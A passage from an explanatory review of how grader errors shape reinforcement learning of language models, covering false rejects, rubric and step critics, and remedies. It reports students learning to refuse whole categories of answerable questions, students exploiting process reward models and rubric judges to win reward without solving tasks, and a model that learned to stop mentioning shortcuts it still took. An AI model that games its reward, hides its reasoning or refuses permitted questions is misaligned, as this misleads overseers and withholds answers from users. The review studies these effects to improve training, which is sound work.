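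The graders included an answer key and several language models that judged answers without seeing a reference answer. The language models gave each answer a probability of being correct. At the usual cutoff of 50%, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that the students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cutoffs. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers and often rejected answers that it rated as very probably right.

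In one set of training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama could answer 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. For example, it rated "Rome" 96% likely to be correct for the Roman Republic, but its cutoff was above 98%. After training, Llama refused to answer for 98% of the 187 other former states whose capitals it could name before, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still answered for nearly all present-day countries.

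To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its rejections, using a milder setting that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They varied only the verdicts on the twelve. When the list accepted all twelve, Llama refused an average of 5% of the former-state capitals outside the training set (0%, 1% and 13% in three runs). When it rejected all twelve, Llama refused an average of 90% (79%, 93% and 100%). All six students refused few questions overall, about 6% to 8% on average.

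With a stricter list, based on another judge, they varied the number of rejections.

| Known former-state answers rejected in training | Llama: unseen ones refused | Qwen: unseen ones refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category. The students were also more extreme than their judges. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

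### Why some errors spread to new questions

The effect of false accepts, by contrast, mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The student had memorised which wrong answer the judge would accept for each training question. For example, a student that learns which wrong author the judge accepts for one novel learns nothing about what to write for another.

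When the judges reject a category, the student can learn a reusable rule, because it can tell from the question that the state no longer exists and the rewarded response is always the same three words. The training set also helped the student distinguish these questions from others about capitals, since 142 of the 750 questions asked for a capital and the judges accepted most of its right answers about familiar countries.

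Yue and Vance compared how far different errors spread by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary, fixed set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting the wrong answers that one judge favours | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
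| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

False accepts and false rejects both spread when they followed a pattern that the student could detect, and neither spread much otherwise. So the contrast between the isolated false accepts and the rejected capitals comes from the pattern, not from whether the grader wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected an answer.

When Yue and Vance prevented the students from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of the former states on which it had refused to answer, and Qwen for about 90%, so the students had retained most of the capitals. Training had changed whether they answered, while a KL penalty kept them close to the original models in other ways. Scattered false rejects could do more damage. On another dataset, the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of the right answers because they didn't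 match its wording. Four of six Qwen students ended up refusing everything, and when forced to answer they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

A jury of five judges didn't prevent the loss. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the judges had low confidence in the same answers. In 76% to 88% of cases where one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges in the comparison rejected it too. A majority vote at the strictest setting therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the students refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions in the category. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train students with it.

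Some of the loss at the strictest setting came from strictness alone. When Yue and Vance rejected right answers at random until the students refused equally often overall, Llama still refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. The milder setting gives clearer evidence, since random rejections there caused a loss of only 4% to 5% for Llama. Two of the four judges caused losses of 42% and 38%, with large differences between runs, while the other two caused losses of 3% and 7%. So a judge at a reasonable setting can cause this problem but doesn't always.

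Students of strict judges refused about as many known answers in total as students of equally strict random graders, so the average scores did not reveal that the refusals fell on different kinds of question. Yue and Vance found the same pattern in a second category, questions asking which country a place is in. On new questions of this kind, Llama students trained with a judge refused 83% of the answers they had been sure of and got right before training, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

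Little of a grader's knowledge transferred to new questions either. Training with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. A student rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers did about as well as one trained with the answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals.

These experiments used short answers from fairly small models, and the students could always get half a point by refusing. Reasoning steps don't usually offer that option, but a student can abandon a method. If a critic keeps rejecting a valid theorem, as the faulty translation in *LeanPRM* did, the student could learn to avoid that theorem on new problems too, though no experiment here tests this. Avoiding it would do little harm if another method works, but a lot if none does.

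### Are false accepts the worse error?

There is a good case that false accepts do more harm than false rejects, though Yue and Vance show that this isn't always true. False accepts limit what best-of-N selection can achieve, and they did slightly more harm at equal J in Rad and colleagues' runs. In Egashira and colleagues' main experiments, false accepts caused every collapse, while false rejects mostly caused delays.

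These results are consistent, given what the student could change in each case. In the arithmetic experiments, the false rejects depended on how the student wrote its answer, so it could avoid them by writing the same right answer differently. In the study of capitals, the judges rejected right answers to a certain kind of question. The student couldn't change the question, so refusing to answer was the only response that was reliably rewarded.

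False accepts can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes training with weak unit tests that wrongly passed some programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised training reward by 8.4 points but changed results on new problems by only 0.2.

An exploitable false accept is still the most destructive error in these experiments, since it reduced accuracy almost to zero. A developer who tracks true accuracy will notice that collapse, but the loss of one category is smaller and much easier to miss.

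### Structure and rate across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies. They argue that the type of damage depends on how the errors are structured, and its severity on how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning. False accepts that the student can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors it can't trigger, such as wrong answer keys, lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between Plesner and colleagues, who planted random errors, and Zhu and Kang, whose errors followed the student's own mistakes.

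The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, and few students had more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results each come from a single run or a single pair of student and judge.

Relying on Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models have probably seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem in a common mathematics test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same Qwen model gained 21.4 points on that test from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. A student's gains on such a test may therefore come from memorisation rather than from tolerance of a bad grader. Zhu and Kang also used this model, but they included some tests released after it.

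The survey covers work up to September 2026, so it doesn't include Yue and Vance's experiments. Their result fits the claim that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate, but it doesn't fit well into the survey's three groups. The student couldn't exploit the false rejects to earn a reward, and its average accuracy showed little harm, yet it stopped answering nearly all the questions in one category.

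## Training runs with real step critics and rubric judges

A student model trained with a real critic changes its writing in response to the critic's mistakes, which, unlike planted errors, no researcher chose. Results of such training runs have ranged from clear gains to near-total collapse. The collapses occurred in runs where the critic's score was the whole reward.

### Attaching each verdict to a step

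Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, gave every reasoning step its own reward, using a rubric written for the problem. They call the method Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards. To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each of about 16,500 mathematics problems several times. An answer key separated the right solutions from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 then compared the two groups and listed what distinguished them. Three types of item affect the step rewards:

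- A SUGGEST item describes a step that a standard solution should contain.
- A PITFALL item describes a known mistake.
- A BONUS item describes an optional extra, such as a much shorter derivation.

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Its SUGGEST items are multiplying the equations to get 12, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting 2 to get the answer, 10. Its PITFALL item is losing the 2 in the expansion.

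The student writes its solution under numbered step headings. A judge, gpt-oss-20B, reads the solution and reports whether each rubric item applies and which step it concerns. SUGGEST items can add up to 0.8 to a response's reward, BONUS items can add up to 1, and PITFALL items can subtract up to 1. Each type's total is divided equally among its items. A step's raw reward is the sum of the points from the items tied to it.

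The algorithm then compares steps with the same number across all responses to the problem, normalising their raw rewards as GRPO does for whole responses. Every token in step k gets

advantage = outcome advantage + normalised rubric reward of step k.

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, based on the final answer and a small reward for following the format.

Suppose the student writes four responses to the problem above (Xie and colleagues used eight). Responses A and B are sound. C drops the 2 and answers 12. D also drops the 2 but answers 10, perhaps from memory. Leaving the BONUS item aside, each SUGGEST item is worth 0.27.

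A, B, C and D all multiply the equations correctly in step 1, so they get the same raw reward, which normalises to zero. In step 2, A and B get 0.27 while C and D get −1, and these rewards normalise to +1 and −1. In step 3, A and B get another 0.27 while C and D get 0, which again normalise to +1 and −1. Adding the outcome advantage to these normalised rewards gives the totals.

| Response | Outcome advantage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
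|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: sound, answer 10 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.58 | +1.58 |
| C: loses the 2, answer 12 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −2.73 | −2.73 |
| D: loses the 2, answer 10 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

Rewarding only final answers would reinforce D's bad expansion, as with Tyrion's "2 days in a day". Here, training suppresses the expansion but still reinforces D's sound first step.

C's first step is just as sound, but it gets −1.73 because the outcome advantage applies to the whole response. The outcome penalty is smaller on hard problems. If only one of eight responses is right, each wrong response has an outcome advantage of −0.38, and a step that is clearly better than the group's average can have a positive total. The method therefore protects good steps in failed responses mainly when most responses fail.

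Normalising each step also changes the effect of the judge's mistakes. If all eight responses get a step right and the judge wrongly fails one of them, that response's step gets −2.65 from the rubric. If the judge wrongly fails all eight, the mistake cancels out.

### How much the step rewards added

Xie and colleagues had a language model judge every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to see how often a single reward for the whole response mislabels its steps. In responses with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these responses contained at least one wrong step. In responses with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right.

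The second figure depends on how the judge counts. The judge was told to assume that all previous steps were correct, so it counts flawless algebra built on an earlier mistake as right. In most of the datasets described earlier, labelling stops at the first mistake, so those steps would be left out. The judge also found no errors in 18 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, so it probably missed some mistakes.

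The main comparison is with Rubrics as Rewards, an earlier method that turns the rubric into a single score for the whole response. Both methods used the same rubrics, judge and problems.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-32B, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Final answers only (DAPO) | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric, one score per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
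| Rubric, one score per step | 72.53 | 75.81 |
| Per step, outcome and rubric merged first | 72.06 | |
| Per step, without normalising each step | 56.76 | |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding right answers. For the smaller student, the rubric adds 1.7 points when it scores whole responses and another 3.6 when it scores steps. Merging the outcome advantage with the rubric reward, instead of keeping them separate, lowers the result by only half a point.

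Without normalisation at each step, items that every response satisfies still earn a reward, and the student learned to put its whole solution under the heading for step 1, which then received all the credit. In one example, that step ran to more than 4,000 tokens.

On OlympiadBench, the smaller student's lead over the student trained on whole-response scores was 0.7 points for the fifth of problems with the shortest solutions and 13.4 points for the fifth with the longest. This fits the arithmetic above if the problems with the longest solutions are also the hardest. But the 32-billion-parameter student led by less than a point on four of the six benchmarks, and one of its two large gains was on Minerva, the benchmark with the shortest solutions.

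The steps are also large. Solutions to AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged 3.6 steps, compared with five to nine in *ProcessBench*. So these results are more about paragraphs or pages of reasoning than single inferences.

On four programming benchmarks, the method beat whole-response rubrics by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Compared with training on test results alone, it was clearly better on only one benchmark and slightly worse on another.

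Rubrics with only one type of item worked almost as well as full rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter student averaged 71.97 with only PITFALL items, which list likely mistakes, so such a list may be enough.

### Fewer loops, and perhaps sounder steps

Xie and colleagues also measured how often the students got stuck revising their own work. They sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, or repeated headings or many paragraphs. The rate was 48.1% with whole-response rubrics and 26.5% with step rewards.

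They argue that a single rubric score rewards visible effort, such as rechecking a result, while a step reward lets the student finish a step and move on. That is plausible, but they don't report the looping rate for the student trained on final answers alone, so the rubric may not be what causes the looping. The untrained model looped more often, in 56.8% of responses, though it rarely used self-correction phrases.

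Looping seems to explain most of the accuracy gain on this benchmark. Among responses that didn't loop, the two students were about equally accurate, at 53.4% with whole-response rubrics and 52.8% with step rewards. When the student trained with whole-response rubrics looped, it was right only 24.2% of the time, and some of its responses ran out of space before reaching an answer.

The evidence for sounder reasoning is much weaker. A language model judged the steps in one response per student to each of the 30 AIME problems. With step rewards, 14 responses had a right answer, and the judge accepted every step in all of them. With whole-response rubrics, 12 had a right answer, and the judge accepted every step in ten of them. One further response had no readable steps. The reported rise in faithful reasoning from 34.5% to 46.7% is therefore a difference of four problems. Even if 15% of the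 right answers from the student trained with step rewards contained a bad step, there would be about a one in ten chance of finding none in a sample of 14.

### The judge behind the step rewards

An appendix compares the training judge's verdicts with labels from two of the authors, who labelled 664 rubric items from 100 responses written during training. They agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied. When the judge and the human labels both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, roughly 28% of verdicts differ from the human labels. The appendix doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects.

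When the judge graded the same responses ten times, its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time, so most of its mistakes aren't random. Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest that this consistency could be a disadvantage, because a student model can only learn to exploit a mistake that recurs.

Responses with right answers satisfied 74.2% of the SUGGEST items. Some of the unmet items may reflect real gaps, but others may be unmet because the student took a different valid route. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may favour one model's usual methods, because that model wrote them all.

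Replacing the judge lowered accuracy only slightly. The smaller student averaged 70.86 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 71.00 with a 4-billion-parameter one, which is half the student's size. Both averages were higher than the one for whole-response rubrics with the original judge. One likely reason is that part of the reward still came from the answer key, which limits how much a poor judge's errors can affect the student.

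### Scoring the whole trace against a rubric

Mang and colleagues removed the answer key from the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each problem, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to apply it. This rubric reward model writes an analysis of the student's solution, then scores the whole solution from 0 to 10. The rubrics target faults seen in earlier solutions. For example, they require explicit links between steps, which are missing when a solution jumps suddenly to the answer.

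In a test before the student model was trained, the rubric model had an F1 score of 0.69 at spotting right answers with flawed reasoning. A language model given a list of typical faults scored 0.55, and a process reward model (PRM) scored 0.38. Of the solutions that the rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one on final answers and one on rubric scores, and gave each up to 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt reached the right answer through reasoning that Gemini accepted. The solve rate was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the one trained on rubric scores. The number of "Miracle Steps", the unexplained jumps described earlier, fell from 175 to 50.

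With so many attempts, occasional false accepts can raise this measure considerably. If 100 attempts at a problem reach the right answer through bad reasoning and Gemini has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the problem has a 63% chance of counting as solved. Gemini also wrote the rubrics and gave the scores from which the reward model learned, so it may favour the style it helped to teach. Mang and colleagues checked for this bias against human labels and found no preference for the rubric-trained student.

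The drop in Miracle Steps is harder to dismiss, and other serious faults also became rarer. The student ignored a necessary condition, such as a nonzero divisor, in 113 cases, down from 232. Errors that had no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

Their experiment compares a rubric with an answer key, while Xie and colleagues compare two ways of using the same rubric. Together, the results suggest that a rubric can make reasoning sounder even when it is used only as a single score, and that assigning its verdicts to individual steps improves accuracy somewhat.

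### Agents without an answer key

An agent that books trips or edits files may take dozens of steps, and often no program can check whether it succeeded. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without telling it which attempts had worked. The judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria for each task and adds to them after seeing the agent's attempts. It marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable and cites the steps responsible. An attempt's reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by the total number of passes and failures.

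GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per attempt, and *DRACO* redistributes it over the steps. Steps tied to passed criteria get a larger share of a positive advantage, and steps tied to failed criteria get a larger share of a negative one. A step never gets the opposite sign to its attempt, so *DRACO* can at most withhold reinforcement from a bad step in a good attempt, whereas Xie and colleagues' method can suppress that step.

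| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Harder tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Reward for real success | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric, one score per attempt | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed rubric, credit by step | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| Changing rubric, one score per attempt | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| Changing rubric, credit by step | 85.3 | 61.5 |

Replacing the success signal with a good judge did not lower performance, which is encouraging for tasks that have no checker. Assigning credit by step is less clearly useful. It added 3.2 points on ordinary tasks when the rubric changed during training, but only 0.8 with a fixed rubric, where it also slightly lowered the score on harder tasks. The student model still reached 81.1% on ordinary tasks when it did the judging itself.

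### Students that exploit a process reward model

Other student models have learned to get high scores from a critic without solving their tasks. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems with only a PRM's score as the reward. The score rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of the answers were right.

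The form of cheating depended on the PRM. One from Skywork rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rewarded very short text that avoided mistakes by containing almost no mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues may have encouraged this by using the Qwen PRM's lowest step score as the reward, because a solution that makes fewer claims has fewer chances of a low score.

Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the student's responses were reworded. Tests on ordinary solutions would not have predicted this. Both PRMs seemed to ignore style in those tests, since rewording a solution changed either one's score by less than 0.1 in most cases. The Qwen PRM had also resisted direct attempts to find text that would inflate its scores. One warning sign before training was that it often still gave high scores to solutions paired with an unrelated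 question.

The low accuracy is less informative than the high scores, because a model this small would solve few of these problems after any training. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) provides a better test of lost ability, because its students were trained on easier problems. Their reward was the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores.

| Student | Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
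| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Right answers | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PRM score | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM score | 92.0 | 61.0 |

The smaller student was less than half as accurate on grade-school problems as the one rewarded for right answers, while the larger student lost almost no accuracy. It's unclear why. A larger student may find it easier to earn a high score by solving the problem, but its PRM was also the same size as the student, which may have affected the result.

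A second PRM wasn't fooled. On a set of hard problems, responses from a student trained on the Qwen PRM averaged 0.51 under that PRM but only 0.03 under the one from *Math-Shepherd*. With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM as the reward, a student that was apparently the same small model scored 36.2% on MATH-500, so it avoided the collapse even though its critic is the weaker of the two on benchmarks. (Agrawal, Liu and Huang also propose a defence, which uses the PRM only when every response to a problem fails.)

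### Credit that drifts away from the criteria

Rubric judges can fail in a similar but slower way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B supplied the reward. Three stronger models that were not used in training checked the judge's verdicts.

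Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just started giving credit for. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three checking models rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | New credits that were wrong during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | From 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | From 63% to 75% |
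| gpt-oss-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The figures before training are shares of all verdicts, so they are lower than the false-accept rates used elsewhere, which count only unmet criteria.

With the weak judge, the student's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still rising at the end. These scores point to a decline in the student trained with the weak judge. The rising share of wrong credits alone wouldn't prove it, because real new credits become rare once the student has met the criteria it can easily meet, and even a constant number of wrong ones then makes up a larger share. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under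 the weak judge.

The wrong credits fall into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied or left out, like Fan and Yoon's "vacuous credit". In the remaining 29.4%, the response covered the right topic but not the specific point. Both judges made these mistakes in almost the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting criteria into single requirements might therefore prevent about a third of the wrong credits for either judge.

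Even after training with the strong judge, models that assessed the responses without a rubric preferred the untrained student, which points to rubric misspecification.

The length of training affects what such experiments can detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. The student models began to exploit six of them at points ranging from 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Xie and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, as did Mang and colleagues. Steps aren't strictly comparable between experiments, but longer runs might have exposed weaknesses in their judges too.

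### A penalty that taught a model to say less

Training can also go wrong when the critic's verdict is right. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

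A step critic can create the same incentive. Suppose a student writes that it will return the value a test expects instead of computing it, and the critic correctly rejects that step. The student can avoid the penalty by solving the task, or it can return the same value and leave out the sentence. Both responses pass the test, and neither contains a step the critic would reject. If solving the task is hard, the second response is easier to find, so training may reinforce it.

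This matters most when the text is evidence about something else, such as what an agent did or why. In a mathematical proof, the written steps are the work, and a rubric can require a justification wherever one is missing. Even then, a student can recall an answer and write a convincing derivation around it. Because Gemini judged only the text, the drop in Miracle Steps could partly reflect better-hidden jumps.

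Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows that rule could still grade the steps of a solution written for the reader and leave the preceding reasoning out of the reward. Xie and colleagues did something similar when they turned off Qwen3's separate thinking mode and graded the solution itself.

### Critics weaker than the student

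If a critic has to be stronger than its student, the most capable models will eventually have no critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker model can help by suggesting how to revise an answer, without having to judge whether the answer is right. The critic comments on whole answers, not on single steps.

In a first test without training, a strong model answered, a weak one commented, and the strong one revised its answer. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on a set of very hard science questions.

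Some of this gain probably comes from having a second try. When Jin and colleagues reused comments that had made a right answer wrong, the revised answers on IFEval still reached 68.3%, well above the score without revision. They didn't test revision without a comment, which would have shown how much the critic contributed.

Training uses a comment only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the comment relevant. The strong model then processes its original answer twice, with and without the comment. Training moves the token probabilities from the pass without the comment towards those from the pass with it, so that the model can later work without the critic.

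| Student and critic | Test | Before | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | IFEval | 61.60% | 68.74% | 68.69% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | Science questions | 38.22% | 42.67% | 39.26% |

The gain in following instructions lasted, but the gain on science questions had mostly disappeared by the end of training. At its peak, the science gain was about five of the 121 test questions. Jin and colleagues chose the best point using those same questions, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

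The weak critic can suggest improvements, but the method also needs known answers to check which revised answers are correct and remove the critic's bad advice. Those known answers wouldn't exist for tasks too hard for anyone to mark.

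## Tests of remedies

Developers can reduce a critic's mistakes before training by improving the critic or its labels, or limit the damage during training by changing how verdicts turn into rewards. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every such remedy against only one kind of error. A remedy that works against random false rejects may not help against a false accept that the student can trigger.

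### Checking the flaws a critic reports

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score whole proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. At first, the reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing a flaw to justify it. Invented flaws do harm if a student or a critic then rewrites the proof to fix them.

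The remedy was a second model that checks whether the flaws reported by the verifier exist and justify its score. It learned to do this from experts' grades of the verifier's written analyses. Its verdict then became part of the verifier's reward, so the verifier no longer received a high reward for a correct score supported by an invented flaw. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. But the second model also produced these quality ratings, so experts might have found a smaller gain.

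When Sanders and colleagues had their rubric judge confirm its own matches, it rejected real errors along with false ones. DeepSeek's second check may have worked better because DeepSeek trained it on experts' grades.

A second check also makes it practical to collect many analyses of one proof. Suppose a single analysis finds a real flaw 30% of the time and wrongly reports one in a sound proof 10% of the time. Eight independent analyses would catch 94% of flawed proofs but raise a false alarm on 57% of sound ones. If the second check confirms 90% of real flaws and 20% of false ones, the detection rate falls to 92% and the false alarm rate to 15%. Analyses by one model aren't really independent, though, and a flaw the verifier never detects will be missed however many analyses are collected.

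Shao and colleagues used this approach to label new proofs, and in the last two rounds of training it replaced human labelling. They report good agreement with experts but no error rates. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a search that ran 64 analyses on each candidate proof. They didn't train a version without the second check, so how much it contributed to that result is unknown. The work covers only whole proofs, and experts had to grade both proofs and analyses.

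Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for phrases that fool a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. False accepts during the student's training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that the old one had caused. A fresh search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Calibrated scores

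A critic is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are sound. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a 26-billion-parameter judge that picks from a list of options, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and gives each a probability. It doesn't write a critique, which saves a lot of computing. They average its answers over different orders of the options, then adjust the probability p with two numbers, c and d, fitted on labelled examples:

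score = σ( c · log(p/(1 − p)) + d ).

As long as c is positive, this adjustment never changes which of two answers scores higher, so calibration can't make a critic better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It can only bring the scores closer to the actual chance that an answer is correct, which helps in choosing a cutoff.

The judge averaged 77.2 on *ProcessBench* with 100 labelled solutions for fitting and 77.0 with none, compared with 72.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The labels did improve the judge's step-level probabilities, reducing the average gap between a step's score and the real frequency of sound steps from 7.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

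For reinforcement learning, Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge that scored final answers, which they fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when trained with an answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. This is a strong result for a judge that never saw the answers to the training problems, although they ran each reward only once and the judge was about 15 times the size of the model being trained. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of calibration, because the only other judge they trained with had been adjusted in the same way.

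The scores were less reliable on hard problems. In a second experiment, the student trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually failed, with extra credit for the steps before the first error. The judge gave the student's answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. The student reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance.

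The overconfidence may come from the examples used for fitting. About 36% of those answers were right, roughly twice the rate on the hard problems. If a score of 0.5 reflects equally strong evidence in both settings, an answer with that score has only a 27% chance of being right on the hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to the hard problems, but they haven't tested this.

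### Moving the cutoff

The same hard problems show what a cutoff does. At 0.5, the judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers and rejected 35% of right ones. The other two rows below are estimates. They assume that the scores, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong. (Curves that match the middle row also predict that a right answer will outscore a wrong one 88% of the time, and the reported figure is 89%.)

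| Cutoff | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kept answers that are right | GRPO signal (perfect critic = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 25% | 15% | 41% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 35% | 58% | 0.53 |
| Higher | 2% | 64% | 79% | 0.48 |

The cutoff matters a great deal when filtering data but hardly at all for GRPO here. The highest cutoff nearly doubles the purity of the kept answers but discards almost two-thirds of the right ones. The last column uses the formula given earlier, J times the ratio of the standard deviations, and treats all the problems as equally hard.

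### Repairing the labels

Labels from sampled continuations often mark a wrong step as correct because a continuation corrects it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a judge model checks each successful continuation for a correction of the step in question. If the judge finds one, that success no longer counts in the step's favour.

In the earlier example, each of eight continuations had a 20% chance of repairing the mistake, and the wrong step passed 83% of the time. If the judge detected four out of five repairs, the step would still pass 28% of the time, because under the lenient rule a single unnoticed repair is enough for it to pass.

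The correction raised the labels' F1 against human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points. A PRM trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on *ProcessBench*, up from 30.4. The PRM then rescored its own training data, and its score replaced any label that differed by more than a set amount. After retraining on the new labels, the PRM reached 57.4.

This further stage was meant to reduce false rejects, but most of the gain came from catching more errors. On OlympiadBench, the share of first errors the PRM found rose from 13% to 23% to 36% over the three versions, while the share of sound solutions it rejected stayed near 40%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the dataset has about a million steps with eight continuations each, and the judge has to read every successful one.

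Agrawal and colleagues changed how the PRM learns from its labels. A PRM usually learns from one step at a time, and about 73% of the steps in PRM800K are sound, so a PRM that passes doubtful steps is usually right. Their method, PRISM, trains on matched pairs instead. The two steps in a pair follow the same problem and the same earlier steps, but one is sound and the other wrong. The PRM minimises

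−log σ( score of the sound step − score of the wrong step ).

Existing labels gave about 26,000 pairs. To get roughly 220,000 without new labels, PRISM also treats later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In the mask problem, "6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days" would count as wrong at the start, before the solution has found the six. This should help a PRM detect sudden jumps, but it could also teach the PRM to reject students' solutions that skip a routine step.

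| PRM, tested on PRMBench | Wrong steps passed | Sound steps failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69% | under 5% | 0.26 |
| Ordinary training on added data | 67% | 6% | 0.27 |
| PRISM | 47% | 13% | 0.40 |

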